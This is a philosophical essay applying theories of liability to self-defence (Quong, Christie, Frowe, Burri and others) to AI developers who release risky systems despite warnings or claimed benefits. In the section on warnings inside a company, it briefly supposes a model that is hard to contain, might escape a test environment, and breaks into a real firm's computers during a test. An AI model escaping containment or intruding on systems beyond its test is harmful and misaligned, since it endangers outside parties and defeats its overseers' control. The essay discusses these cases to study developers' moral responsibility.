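On Quong's account, liability depends on what the evidence supports, whatever the developer wants or believes. Christie thinks this leads Quong to the wrong verdict in a case he calls Murder by Trolley 2. A runaway trolley appears to be heading for five people trapped on the track. Albert can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill Betty. He has good evidence that this would save the five, but he ignores the evidence and diverts the trolley because he hates Betty and wants her dead. In fact, the five were never in danger.

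Albert's evidence gave him a lesser-evil justification, which doesn't depend on Betty lacking any rights, so he is not liable on Quong's account. Christie finds this counterintuitive because Albert is culpable both for ignoring the evidence and for doing what he believes is wrong. He also treats Betty with less respect, in the ordinary sense of the word, than she is owed. The culpability account implies that he is liable, which seems right.

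Quong could get the same result by adding that people are also liable if they culpably threaten someone. Resident would still be liable under the original conditions, and the careful driver would still not be liable. But Quong would have to give up his claim that people become liable "when, and only when" they act as if others lack rights. Betty's defenders would also have to know what Albert was thinking, though this is a smaller problem than it seems, since Quong's account already requires them to know what evidence Albert had.

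Suppose a Malicious Researcher has the same excellent evidence of safety as the Reassured Developer, but releases the system in the faint hope that it will kill people. Despite the evidence, it is about to do so. This researcher resembles a man who buys his rich uncle a plane ticket, hoping that the plane will crash. If it does, the man is nasty and gets what he wanted, but it would be odd to say that his uncle had a right not to be given the ticket. Albert, by contrast, knows that the trolley will kill Betty, and only the need to save the five could justify that. So one might accept that the Malicious Researcher is not liable, but still think that Albert is. Christie's case matters more for developers who know that the danger is serious and rely on the benefits to justify it.

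The Malicious Researcher also raises a difficulty for Quong's practice argument, which requires the harm to be incidental. If harm is incidental only when the person doesn't want it, the researcher fails this condition, and motives matter after all. Quong could reply that whether harm is incidental depends on the act rather than the person's motives. The release of a well-tested system can succeed without anyone dying, whatever the researcher hopes. This reading fits better with his view that rights concern conduct rather than attitudes.

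Suppose an Alarmed Researcher has the same evidence but is convinced, for no good reason, that the system will kill everyone. She releases it anyway to get her bonus. Like the driver with an irrational fear about his brakes, she is liable on Burri's proposal but not on Quong's account. Yet she does not seem to have respected anyone's rights, because she was willing to let everyone die for money. She escapes liability on Quong's account only because her belief was unreasonable.

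Few alarmed researchers are likely to be quite like her, because an expert's alarm is often itself evidence. An experienced firefighter may feel uneasy about a floor without being able to say why. If firefighters with her experience are usually right about this, her unease gives everyone a reason to get out, including colleagues who see nothing wrong. The same may be true of a researcher who has spent months working with a system. If her judgement has a good record and she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of disaster, then neither she nor an employer who knows her estimate has evidence that puts the risk at one in a trillion.

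## Are researchers liable if they ignore strong warnings?

The Heedless Developer believes that the system is safe but ignores strong warnings that it isn't. Quong's closest case is a driver who speeds to get to the movies and endangers a pedestrian. Quong, as quoted by Christie, says that speeding is impermissible given the driver's evidence because it puts people who have forfeited nothing in too much danger. He adds that it could have been permissible only if the pedestrian had been liable. So if the pedestrian is not liable and the car is about to hit her, the driver is liable.

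The same reasoning seems to apply to AI. Suppose a researcher's own testers have good evidence of a 10 percent chance that her system will kill large numbers of people, and they tell her so. She doesn't believe them and releases the system to meet a deadline. Meeting a deadline can't justify that risk, so it seems the release could have been permissible only if the people at risk had no right against it. They do have that right, so she is liable once the system threatens them, even though she sincerely believed it was safe.

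The weak point in this argument is the word "only".

### Albert and the obstacle

In Christie's Negligent Trolley Mistake, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people trapped on a track. An obstacle will stop it before it reaches them, and Albert would see the obstacle if he took a good look. He doesn't, so he concludes that the five are about to die and diverts the trolley onto a side-track, where it kills Betty.

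Christie then changes only what Albert believes. In one variation, Albert diverts the trolley because he believes, without justification, that Betty is liable to be killed. In another, Murder by Trolley, he doesn't think he is permitted to divert it, but does so because he hates her. In all three versions, the available evidence shows that the five are safe, so diverting the trolley is impermissible on that evidence. Albert is also culpable in all three, and he seems clearly liable.

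But Albert's act could have been permissible even if Betty had all her usual rights. If there had been no obstacle, he would have had a lesser-evil justification, because killing Betty would have saved five people. If the trolley would not have seriously hurt her, he might even have been required to divert it.

Likewise, the speeding driver might have been justified if his passenger had been bleeding to death, as might the researcher if her system had been the only way to stop a plague. Christie notes that the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff independently made a similar point in an online discussion of Quong's book.

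Quong might answer that we shouldn't invent dying passengers, since there weren't any. But he also has to change the story, because the pedestrian is just walking along the street and would be liable only if she had done something to forfeit her rights. Christie argues that if we may change the story to make her liable, it is arbitrary to rule out changing it to give the driver some other justification.

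One could also answer that Quong offers his conditional as an account of "paradigmatic" cases of liability, and that the trolley cases are unusual. Christie replies that Quong would then have to explain which cases are paradigmatic and what his account implies about the rest. Murder by Trolley would be especially hard to set aside, because the Albert who kills Betty out of hatred is not very different from the Albert who sets out to murder her for her inheritance.

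The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from Clark's 2026 article, *"As If"*. Quong's account implies that a person who wrongly believes they have a lesser-evil justification is not liable, because they do not deny that the victim has rights. Albert is such a person in the original version of the case, where he thinks he is saving five people.

If these objections succeed, Quong's account gets its verdicts backwards. Resident would be liable even though he did his best on misleading evidence, while the account would give no reason why someone who commits murder with a trolley is liable. Quong replied to Christie in 2023, but the two repairs considered next are built from passages in his earlier book.

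### Changing only the victim's rights

Quong tells us to remove only the evidence of liability when considering defenders such as Resident, but one could extend this instruction to impermissible acts. We would ask whether the act would have been permissible if the victim had lacked the relevant right and everything else in the case, including the obstacle on the track, had stayed the same.

This is less arbitrary than Christie suggests. Suppose someone takes your bicycle to go to the shops. Taking it would have been permissible if you had lent it to them, or if they had needed it to get an injured child to hospital. But there was no injured child, so given the actual facts, they could have been entitled to take it only if you had no right to stop them. It seems natural to say they treated you as if you had no such right, even though an emergency could have made taking it permissible.

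However, it is difficult to change *only* whether someone is liable. On Quong's definition, a person is liable to a harm only if imposing it is part of defending someone from a wrongful threat. The speeding driver is going to see a film, so he isn't defending anyone. To make the pedestrian liable, we would have to imagine that she was threatening somebody and running her over would help save them. The drive would then have a much better justification than seeing a film. Quong's example therefore seems to need the sort of change that this repair is meant to rule out.

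Consent works better as an example. The pedestrian could be a stunt performer who has agreed to stand beside the road while the driver speeds past. The speed, the danger and the driver's reasons can all stay the same, but she has waived her right against the risk. Condition (a) allows this because it covers anyone who lacks a right, not only people who lost it by attacking someone.

But some acts would be wrong even if the victim had consented. If Betty had told Albert he could send the trolley her way, it might still have been wrong to kill her for no reason. Removing her right would then not make the act permissible, so the murderer would again escape liability.

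The problem is worse for an AI system that might kill everyone. Even if every living person had agreed to a 10 percent risk of extinction, releasing the system would probably still be wrong, because it might also kill countless animals and prevent future generations from existing. The researcher would then fail to meet condition (a), and would wrongly escape liability because her project was too terrible for even universal consent to justify.

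Quong could avoid this result by asking whether the act would *wrong the victim*, instead of whether it would be permissible overall. Killing Betty without her consent plainly wrongs her, while killing her with it might be wrong without wronging her. But this version may make too many people liable. The engineer who diverts a trolley to save five people infringes the workman's right. If this wrongs the workman, the engineer would be liable for a justified act, which Quong denies. So the test has to pick out acts that are unjustified because of what they do to the victim.

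### A separate clause for impermissible acts

The other repair does this directly. Quong could keep his three conditions for people like Resident and add that a person is also liable if:

- their act is impermissible on their evidence because of the danger it poses to someone else; and
- that person has a right against the danger and now faces it.

Applying the clause doesn't require working out what would have made the act permissible, so it avoids Christie's question about which imaginary changes to allow. Diverting the trolley was impermissible because it would kill Betty for nothing. The clause also covers acts that are wrong for several reasons, as long as the danger to the victim alone would have made them wrong. The researcher who risks killing everyone is therefore liable, even if her project is also wrong for other reasons.

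The word "because" is needed to exclude acts that are impermissible for reasons unrelated to the risk they impose. Suppose a man has promised to sit with a dying friend, but drives carefully to the cinema instead, and a freak accident sends his car towards a pedestrian. The trip was impermissible only because he had promised to be with his friend. It would be strange if this made him liable to be killed by the pedestrian when a careful driver who had made no such promise was not. Similarly, a researcher who releases a well-tested system in breach of her employment contract has wronged her employer, but has not taken an unacceptable risk with anyone's life.

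This repair gives more plausible verdicts than the first one, but Quong's account would no longer rest on a single idea. Resident is liable because he relied on misleading evidence that the twin had lost a right. The speeding driver had no such evidence and may never have doubted that pedestrians have rights. Quong could say that both men failed to show other people the concern and respect they were due. But treating people as if they lacked rights would then be only one way of failing to respect them, and he would have to withdraw his claim that we become liable "when, and only when" we treat people that way.

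The new clause is also very close to Burri's proposal to tie liability to subjective impermissibility, so Quong would be explaining cases of ignored warnings in much the same way as his critic. Burri's 2025 account arguably explains these cases more simply. On that account, other people's rights give us duties about how to deliberate as well as how to act, so a researcher who won't think about a warning has already failed to respect the people it concerns.

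Both repairs also leave open which harms count towards liability. Suppose a driver is going slightly too fast when a falling branch smashes his windscreen and the car swerves towards a pedestrian. A car under the branch at the legal speed would have swerved too. Speeding was wrong because it made stopping in time harder, but that played no part in this accident. Now suppose testers warn a researcher that her system could help people make biological weapons. She releases it anyway, and a different fault, which nobody could have foreseen, causes it to shut down hospital ventilators.

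It seems that a person should be liable only for the dangers that made her act wrong. Otherwise, a warning about one danger would make the researcher liable for every danger. On this view, she would not be liable to defensive harm for the ventilators, though people could still blame her for ignoring the warning about weapons. She may therefore escape liability for deaths that she would have prevented by heeding the warning. But the fact that heeding it would have prevented them doesn't seem enough to make her liable. The driver would also have avoided the branch if he had driven more slowly, since he would have been further back along the road.

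Quong might instead give up the requirement that people must threaten someone's rights to be liable. Bowen and Goodrich replace it with the requirement that liable people act impermissibly, all things considered. According to the encyclopedia, this could explain how people become liable for acts that affect who will exist. Suppose a researcher releases a system despite a warning that it will cause terrible suffering in a century. The release also changes so many lives that none of the people who suffer would otherwise have been born. If their lives are still worth living, it is unclear that she has wronged them, but she may well have acted impermissibly.

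However, Bowen and Goodrich's requirement is only a necessary condition for liability, so meeting it doesn't by itself show that anyone is liable. And if we judged permissibility on the evidence, as Quong does, the requirement would imply that Resident was not liable, whereas Quong designed his account to explain why Resident was liable.

With the separate clause, the Heedless Developer is liable. Other theories of liability would mostly agree, but they are less likely to agree about why. The reason matters because people can fail to heed a warning in several ways.

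### Four researchers

Suppose four researchers at different companies each have a system that testers think may be dangerous. All four release their systems, and soon the systems are about to kill people.

The **Dismissive Researcher** reads the testers' report but doesn't believe it. She is like a landlord who hears from a gas engineer that the boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, and decides that engineers always say this sort of thing. On Quong's repaired account, she is liable because the report is good evidence of danger, even though it didn't persuade her. She is also liable on Burri's proposal.

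The culpability account is less clear about whether the Dismissive Researcher is liable. Quong describes it as treating reckless or negligent people as fully culpable unless they have an excuse. Christie thinks negligent people may be less culpable than those who pose the same threat intentionally, but he treats Albert as culpable for not looking down the track. When discussing duress, however, Christie suggests defining culpability as knowingly acting in ways that you believe are wrong. Neither she nor the Albert who thinks he is saving five people does that, so the culpability account needs a broader definition to hold them liable.

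The moral responsibility account could face a similar problem. The encyclopedia quotes Otsuka's suggestion that a threatener is morally responsible if she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and "aware of the dangerousness of what she is doing". Someone who thinks her system is perfectly safe might seem to lack this awareness. But Otsuka holds the careful driver liable even though she knows only that driving carries a small risk. The Dismissive Researcher presumably knows at least that AI systems sometimes turn out to be dangerous.

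The **Incurious Researcher** suspects that a test would turn up something bad, so she doesn't run it. Skipping the test doesn't let her avoid liability on an account that depends on evidence, because even without results she has evidence that the test is worth running. Suppose that 10 percent of systems like hers are dangerous, and that a week of testing would catch nine out of ten of those. If she releases the system untested, there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous. If she tests it first and releases it only if it passes, the chance that she releases a dangerous system is 1 percent. People can reasonably demand that she spend a week on this. Releasing the system untested is therefore impermissible on the evidence she has, even though she knows nothing about the particular fault that is about to kill people.

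Suppose instead that she planned further ahead. A year ago she ordered her staff to send her only good news, and she has since forgotten the order. When she releases the system, all the evidence she can find suggests it is safe. The release may then be permissible on her evidence, but giving the order was impermissible, because it foreseeably made a dangerous release more likely and did no good that could justify the risk. On Quong's account, people are liable for particular acts, and the relevant act need not be the last one, so she may be liable for giving the order.

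A different version of the case is harder. Suppose an outside laboratory has tested the system and sent the Incurious Researcher a report, which she leaves unopened because she is afraid of what it says. The report makes an excellent, though mistaken, case that the system is safe. If her available evidence includes the report, then the release is permissible and she is not liable, even though she refused to read it. If her evidence includes only what she has read, then she is liable, but on that narrow view of evidence, anyone could escape a warning by not reading it.

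It seems better to include the unread report and accept that she has been lucky. A supporter of Quong can add that she deserves blame for leaving it in the drawer, since on his view someone can be blameworthy without being liable. Burri's proposal would hold her liable if she believed the system was too dangerous to release.

The **Studious Researcher** takes the warning seriously. She spends two months on it and concludes that the testers made a mistake. If she is right, the warning was weaker than it looked, but that doesn't show that the system is safe.

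Suppose that 1 percent of comparable systems are dangerous, and that testers are ten times as likely to raise an alarm about a dangerous system as about a safe one. An alarm then raises the chance that the system is dangerous to about 9 percent. If the Studious Researcher shows that testers are only twice as likely to raise it about a dangerous system, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If she shows that the alarm is worthless, the chance falls back to 1 percent, which is still a thousand times greater than 1 in 100,000. To release the system, she would need evidence of her own that it was safe.

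Now suppose that she does have such evidence, but her argument against the testers contains a subtle error. The testers were right, and the evidence as a whole still points to serious danger. She didn't ignore them, so the culpability account would probably not hold her liable. On Burri's 2025 account, she may have respected everyone's rights by deliberating as she should. On Quong's account, careful study is no defense if the evidence doesn't support her conclusion.

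This seems harsh, but how harsh it is depends on the error. Quong thinks what Albert can foresee about his phone depends on his expertise. If almost any expert would have made the same mistake as the Studious Researcher, the danger was arguably not foreseeable to her, and she is in much the same position as the Reassured Developer. If most of her colleagues would have spotted the mistake, she could have asked one of them to check her work. This would have been especially sensible if she stood to gain from the release, because people are better at finding faults in arguments that would cost them money than in arguments that would make them money.

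The **Cautious Researcher** acts on the warning. She makes three of the five changes her testers recommend, which reduces the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. Her precautions count in her favour because they change the act we have to assess, which is now the release of the improved system. But a driver who slows down from 80 miles an hour to 50 is still speeding if the limit is 30, and a 1 percent chance of killing large numbers of people is far greater than the risk of a careful drive.

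Whether she is liable depends largely on the two changes she didn't make. If those changes would have taken another month and removed most of the remaining risk, people could reasonably have demanded that she make them. If nobody knew how to reduce the risk further, people could have demanded that she not release the system until somebody did.

She might complain that she is now no better off than the Dismissive Researcher, who did nothing. One answer draws on Burri's 2025 account, on which how much harm a person is liable to depends on what defenders reasonably perceive as necessary and proportionate given that person's disrespectful conduct. Someone who made three of five changes has shown less disrespect than someone who made none, so she might be liable to less harm.

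Quong's account also gives her no reason to regret her precautions, because the testers' report was part of her evidence whether or not she acted on it. If the culpability account depends on what she believed, making the three changes could worsen her position on that account by proving that she knew about the danger.

### Warnings inside a company

Each of these researchers has only one report to deal with. Warnings inside a company may be harder to interpret because they can come from many people and relate to several decisions.

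Suppose many employees of an AI company no longer believe it can safely release its strongest model, which has been hard to control in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, but others think the company should stop training such models.

The test results matter more than employees' fears. An employee might be anxious by temperament or have read too many alarming forecasts, but a model that is hard to contain in a test gives everyone who knows about it a reason to worry. A company with such results couldn't dismiss the danger as outsiders' speculation. But knowing that a model is hard to control isn't enough to estimate how likely it is to kill anyone, and the employees disagree about what the results mean.

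It also matters which act the warning is about. A warning that a model can't be safely released is most directly a reason not to release it, and a company that keeps the model to itself has not ignored that warning. But a model might do harm without being released, for instance by escaping a test environment. If the results suggest this could happen, they also bear on whether to train such a model and let staff use it.

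A company can also learn from another company's accident. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into computers, and tells the model that everything in the test is simulated. But someone has accidentally connected the test to the internet, and the model breaks into a real firm's computers. The developer investigates and publishes its findings in September.

The findings alone can't show what evidence the developer had before the accident. That depends on whether anyone could have noticed the connection and whether earlier tests had given any sign that the model would behave this way. But the findings add to the evidence available from September onwards. If a second developer ran a similar test in October without checking the connection, it would be taking a risk that the first had already described. Two developers could therefore run the same test with the same fault a few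 months apart, and perhaps only the later one would be acting impermissibly, given the evidence available to it.

Now suppose that a leading company puts off training its next model for six weeks so that it can improve its security.

The delay is not necessarily an admission that the company had strong evidence of danger, because people also postpone things over risks they consider small. A pilot might delay a flight to check a warning light without thinking that the plane will crash.

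The delay is better evidence of what burdens developers can bear. On Quong's theory, whether people can reasonably demand a precaution depends partly on how much it would burden the person taking it. If one leading company can bear a six-week delay, it is harder for another to argue that asking it to do the same is unreasonable. A smaller company with less money might still have a reasonable objection.

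Whether a delay is an adequate response to a warning depends on how the developer uses the time. If the Cautious Researcher waited six weeks, learned nothing new, and released her system unchanged, the people at risk would be no safer. Waiting until she had made the two remaining changes would be different, because she would then release the system only once it was safer.

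## What if developers admit the risk but say the benefits justify it?

Suppose the Candid Developer accepts warnings that a new system has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, but plans to release it anyway. The system might cure diseases that kill millions of people every year, and if the Candid Developer doesn't build it, a less careful rival will.

Anthropic, for example, gives reasons like these in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It says that such models might help defeat diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. It describes developing a potentially dangerous technology as "a calculated bet". The company thinks that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier.

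The practice argument relied on tiny risks and shared benefits, so developers who admit that the risk is serious can't use it. They might have a lesser-evil justification, but only if taking the risk prevents much greater harm.

### Overriding a right without denying it

On Quong's account, the engineer who kills a workman to save five people is not liable, because the engineer has no evidence that the workman has lost a right. If the Candid Developer's argument is as good as the engineer's, the developer is not liable either.

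The workman keeps his right, which is why the engineer needs the benefits to outweigh the harm by a large margin and why the workman may have a claim to compensation. The Candid Developer can likewise tell the people at risk that they have a right against the release, but that the stakes are high enough to override it. This may not comfort them much, but it doesn't treat them as lacking rights.

In the 2015 symposium paper *Claim Rights, Duties and Lesser-Evil Justifications*, Frowe argues that Quong's treatment of people like the workman is inconsistent with the rest of his view. If the workman can't reasonably demand that the engineer let five people die, then on Quong's theory he seems to have no right against the diversion, so there is no right to override. The engineer would still not be liable, because he would not be mistaken about the workman's rights. But Quong would need another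 explanation of why saving two people isn't enough to justify the diversion and why anybody owes the workman compensation.

Some philosophers think the engineer is liable despite being justified, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, among them. On this view, threatening someone with unjust harm is enough for liability, even if the threat is justified. One argument is that people can claim compensation for justified harms, so perhaps they may also prevent them. But if the government demolishes your house to build a road, you may not use force to stop the demolition, even though you are owed compensation.

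Bowen and Goodrich have a simpler explanation of why the engineer is not liable. They think an action makes someone liable only if it is impermissible, and the engineer's action is permissible.

### When the evidence is misleading

Quong's verdict stays the same if the five people were never in danger but the engineer had excellent evidence that they were, because the engineer's justification still doesn't depend on the workman lacking a right.

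This result is hard to justify to the workman. He is as innocent as the twin in Mistaken Attacker, and the engineer is about to kill him because of an equally reasonable mistake. Yet on Quong's account, Resident is liable and the engineer is not. Quong can say that only Resident relied on evidence that his victim had lost a right. The workman may still have an agent-relative prerogative to save himself, but a passer-by can't defend him on the grounds that the engineer is liable.

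Christie thinks the verdict is clearly wrong when the person is also culpable, as in Murder by Trolley 2, where Albert ignores good evidence that he is saving five people and diverts the trolley because he hates Betty. A developer could be similarly culpable without hating anyone. Suppose a Cynical Developer commissions a careful report, which concludes that a new system will prevent far more deaths than it risks causing. The developer thinks the report is nonsense but publishes it to silence critics, and releases the system to make money. The report was reasonable given everything anyone knew, but it was mistaken, and the system is about to kill people.

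On Quong's account, the report protects the developer from liability even though the developer never believed it. Under both the culpability account and Burri's proposal, the developer would be liable because the release was wrong in light of the developer's own beliefs. Quong could again add a clause about culpable threats, but the sincere Candid Developer would still not be liable.

Frowe's view gives victims more protection in these cases. She thinks a person may defend herself against harm that only appears, on the evidence, to be justified as the lesser evil, but not against harm that really is. The workman may therefore resist if the five are in fact safe, but not if they are in danger.

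The engineer's diversion both kills the workman and saves the five, whereas the Candid Developer's release will either cure diseases or kill everyone. If it is about to kill everyone, nobody will be left to cure, so the facts don't justify the release, however good the odds looked beforehand. On Frowe's view, people may therefore defend themselves, for instance by shutting the system down. The main exception would be if a rival's system would have killed everyone anyway.

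The facts might justify releasing a system that causes a smaller disaster. Suppose a system is about to kill a million people in the course of curing a disease that would otherwise kill 20 million, and nobody can stop the deaths without losing the cure. According to the encyclopedia, Frowe thinks the workman may not even harmlessly prevent the engineer from saving the five, so she would presumably say that the million may not switch the system off. Many people will find this hard to accept. McMahan thinks the workman may jam the switch by remote control, but may not kill the engineer. Quong thinks he may kill the engineer if doing so doesn't prevent the rescue.

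Frowe's reason is that lesser-evil justifications usually *require* people to act. She argues that if morality requires the engineer to divert the trolley, it can't also permit the workman to stop him. Most philosophers who consider the question think instead that the engineer may do nothing. If Frowe is right, a developer with a sound lesser-evil argument would normally be wrong to stop, unless continuing required too great a sacrifice. A developer who would drop the project as soon as another business became more profitable probably doesn't see it as a rescue.

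### Do the benefits justify the risk?

Not every benefit can support a lesser-evil justification. Suppose killing the workman would give a billion people an hour of entertainment. If each of them would pay a dollar for it, the entertainment is worth $1 billion, or 100 lives at $10 million each. The engineer still may not kill the workman, because no one who misses an hour of entertainment is in danger, however many people miss it.

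Curing cancer is a much better reason, because people with cancer will otherwise die. Other benefits are harder to classify. Higher incomes prevent harm if they let hungry people eat enough, but not if they let rich people buy larger houses. A developer who cites "economic growth" has to say how much of it would go to people in serious need.

The Candid Developer adds up the lives that the system might save, so they must also add up the lives that it might end. With careful driving, it was unclear whether to consider people's claims one at a time or add them together. The answer is clearer here, because harms to different people add up in a lesser-evil justification, though not, on Rodin's model, in judging liability. The engineer's justification, for example, relies on there being five people on the track.

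A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so a system that was certain to bring forward a complete cure by ten years would save about 100 million lives. That is 1.25 lives saved for each expected death, compared with five in the trolley case. Nobody knows exactly how high this ratio must be to justify the killing, and Bowen and Goodrich invite readers who doubt that five is enough to imagine more people on the track. But few philosophers would let the engineer kill four people to save five, which is the same ratio as in the cancer example.

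The developer's case gets weaker if we count years of life, because most people who die of cancer are older than the average person a catastrophe would kill. It gets stronger if the system would also cure other diseases, or if the risk is lower. At a risk of 0.1 percent, the same cure would save 12.5 lives for each expected death.

However, the developer could release the system later. Suppose waiting a year would delay the cure by a year, and 10 million people would die as a result. If the developer has to save five lives for each expected death, saving those 10 million people could justify at most 2 million extra expected deaths, or an additional 1 in 4,000 chance of killing everyone. So if another year's work would reduce the risk from 1 percent to anything below 0.975 percent, the developer should wait. The developer would have to repeat the calculation the following year.

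The encyclopedia describes a case of Frowe's that suggests an even stricter test. Two trolleys are each heading for a different group of five people, and a bystander has time to divert only one. Diverting the first would kill a workman, while diverting the second would send it down an empty track. It seems wrong to divert the first, because the bystander could save as many people without killing anyone. Similarly, if the Candid Developer could save as many lives by building specialised tools for drug research, it would be hard to justify building something that might kill everyone, even if the specialised tools would save different people.

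### Would a rival build it anyway?

If someone will build a dangerous system whatever the Candid Developer does, then replacing it with a safer one prevents harm directly. The argument about rival developers therefore doesn't depend on benefits such as a cure for cancer.

This argument is very strong in its best form. Suppose you are a passenger who has never driven, and you grab the wheel when the driver faints. You may well hit someone, but everyone on the road is safer than if you had done nothing, so nobody can reasonably demand that you let go. A developer who really did replace a more dangerous rival could give the same justification to everyone at risk.

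But both developers might build dangerous systems. Suppose the rival's system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and the Candid Developer's has a 5 percent chance. If the Candid Developer's project makes the rival quit, the risk falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. If the rival carries on, and the two risks are independent, the total rises to 14.5 percent. The Candid Developer therefore lowers the overall risk only if the chance that the rival quits is more than about 47 percent.

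Competition might also make the rival less careful. If competition would raise the rival's risk from 10 percent to 12 percent, the Candid Developer would need at least a 56 percent chance of making the rival give up. Even a developer that is safer than its competitors needs evidence that its work will stop them, or at least make them safer, for example by developing precautions that they will copy.

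The rival can make the same argument. Suppose five developers each say they are building AI because they are more careful than the other four. At least four of them are wrong. If all a developer knows is that it is one of five companies that believe this about themselves, it has little reason to trust its own opinion. It would need evidence the others lack, such as safety tests that outsiders have checked.

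Even if every developer is equally careful, the argument can lead them all to do something they couldn't justify as a group. If each of five systems has an independent 5 percent chance of killing everyone, the total risk is about 23 percent. Each developer can truthfully say that the risk would still be about 19 percent if it withdrew. But each developer goes ahead partly because the other four do, so the developers as a group can't use the race to justify their part in it.

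The encyclopedia's Bathtub case shows why it isn't enough for a developer to say that others would have done the same. A man wants to drown his victim in a bath and offers $20 to anyone who will help. While he holds the victim down, 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water, though 100 litres would be enough. The victim would have drowned without any one helper's litre, but it still seems plausible that each helper may lose some protection. If the Candid Developer's system adds to the danger, the developer can't justify adding to it on the grounds that the danger would have been serious anyway.

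A supporter of the rival argument could reply that the helpers want the $20, whereas the Candid Developer wants to make the world safer. That difference would matter if the developer were actually making the world safer. But a helper who joins in because he hopes to pour more slowly than the others hasn't helped the victim if the bath fills up anyway.

How the race began may also matter. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a victim destroys a Taser that would have safely stopped an attacker and has only a gun left. It seems doubtful that killing the attacker then counts as necessary. A developer who campaigned against an agreement to slow down, and now says that nobody else will slow down, is in a similar position. Still, the Candid Developer's part in causing the race doesn't make the rival's system less dangerous. Going ahead might be the best remaining option, even if the earlier campaign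 was wrong. On Quong's account, people are liable for particular acts, so we would have to assess the campaign separately from the release.

The rival argument also gives the Candid Developer a reason to seek an agreement. If the only objection to stopping is that others would continue, the developer should be willing to stop when others will too. A developer who refused would seem to be relying on some other reason, such as profit or the expected benefits, and would have to defend that reason instead.

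### Claims that count for less

In his formal statement, Quong asks whether an act's permissibility depends on the victim *lacking* a right. But Christie also quotes two passages where Quong's wording is broader. In one, a threatener acts as though certain people's rights were fewer or "less stringent" than everyone else's. In the other, Quong allows that the evidence might show only that a person's claims "have less weight", not that the person has lost them.

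This wording could apply to developers who give everyone rights but give some people's rights too little weight. Suppose a system would prevent 2,000 deaths in the developer's own country and cause 1,000 abroad. Saving two people for every one killed does not justify the deaths. But the developer's economists value lives by income, so they count each death abroad as a third of a death at home. On their figures, the system saves six people for every one it kills.

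The developer has not assumed that foreigners have no right to live, but the release could be permissible only if their claims had much less weight than other people's, and they don't. If Quong's account depends on people getting the concern and respect they are due, this developer should count as liable under it. The formal statement would have to change, perhaps to "lacks a moral right *or has a weaker one than she in fact has*", where "she" is B.

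That change would partly answer Clark's objection that, on this account, people who wrongly believe they have a lesser-evil justification escape liability. Someone who kills one person to save two, believing that saving two is enough to justify the killing, treats the victim's right as weaker than it is. But someone who kills one person to save five, on misleading evidence that the five are in danger, gives the right its proper weight and is mistaken only about the danger. Christie's Albert would therefore still not be liable.

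The new wording may cover too much. Whenever people take unjustified risks with others, we can say that they gave the others' claims too little weight. The speeding driver, for example, gives a pedestrian's life too little weight compared with a film. Quong could limit the wording to people who treat some claims as weaker *relative to others*, as he puts it in one passage. But then a developer who undervalued everybody's life equally, including their own, would escape liability. It seems strange that someone could avoid liability by being careless with more people.

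A calculation can also treat people as lacking rights even if it values every life equally. Suppose the Candid Developer gives every life the same value and finds that the system will save 100 million people but cause 80 million expected deaths. On these figures, the developer is right to conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, but a lesser-evil justification requires a substantial margin because the people at risk have rights. If they had all agreed to the risk, a small margin might have been enough. Leaving future generations aside, the release could therefore be permissible only if people lacked a right that they in fact have, so it meets the condition in Quong's original wording.

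So the developer might still be liable on Quong's account. Liability depends on whether the release would be permissible once we give people's rights their full weight, not on whether the developer talks about rights or adds up costs and benefits.

### People who gain little, and people who say no

The workman gains nothing from the diversion, but the Candid Developer might say that most of the people AI endangers could also benefit from it. Someone dying of cancer might gladly accept a 1 percent risk of death for a good chance of a cure.

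But a healthy farmer who lives a day's journey from the nearest clinic may gain almost nothing from the cure and still face the same risk. Justifying that risk by the average benefit hides the fact that she bears it for other people. This doesn't by itself treat her claim as weaker. The developer could give her claim full weight and still argue that the lives saved elsewhere outweigh it by a large enough margin, but couldn't tell her that the risk is in her own interest.

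A developer can't justify imposing a risk on someone who has refused it by showing that the person would probably be better off. Likewise, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who has refused, however good the odds. People are entitled to decide which risks to take with their own bodies, even if that means living with an illness rather than facing a 1 percent chance of death.

A fair vote might make the developer's decision more legitimate, but it wouldn't entirely solve the problem. If 60 percent of the world's population voted to accept the risk, they would waive their own rights, but not those of the other 40 percent. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who is beating his five adult children, four of whom refuse help while one asks for it. Many people think a neighbour may still step in, because the other four can't give up the fifth child's protection.

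Refusals by the people the developer hopes to *save* may matter too. In a case the encyclopedia takes from Jonathan Parry, someone is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people inside. A rescuer can stop him with a grenade, but the blast will also kill a bystander. Suppose that saving five people justifies killing the bystander, but saving four does not, and that four of the five don't want to be rescued. On Parry's view, the rescuer must not count the benefit to those four, and saving the fifth can't justify the bystander's death.

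If this is right, the Candid Developer can't count every cancer patient as a reason to go ahead. Some patients might refuse a cure that came with a 1 percent chance of killing their children. The developer would have to leave them out of the calculation, and a project expected to save 100 million people might have far fewer willing beneficiaries.

One objection is that this lets some patients block a cure that others desperately want. In the lift, four people can in effect condemn the fifth, but only because the rescue would kill an innocent bystander. If a cure endangered nobody else, the patients who wanted it could take it.

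### Acts that wrong no one

Consent can remove a person's complaint about an act without making the act permissible. In a case Bowen and Goodrich call Consent to Harm, a man who used to suffer from migraines agrees to die so that a stranger can avoid a ten-hour migraine. He understands what he is agreeing to, so killing him would not violate his rights. But it would still be wrong, because his life is worth far more than ten hours without a migraine. Bowen and Goodrich think anyone who killed him would be liable to *some* harm, though not to being killed.

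On Quong's account, the killer would not be liable, because no one's right is at stake. Bowen and Goodrich accept that violating someone's rights is serious enough to make a person lose their own protection, but they see no reason why it should be the only thing that is.

Their favourite example is about future people. Alma can deplete the world's resources or conserve them. If she depletes them, people will be slightly better off for a century, but the quality of life several centuries from now will be much lower. Her choice also affects who is born, so the people living then would not otherwise have existed, and their lives will still be worth living. Alma seems to act wrongly if she depletes the resources, but it is hard to find anyone she wrongs, because the people who live in the poorer world can't say she made them worse off.

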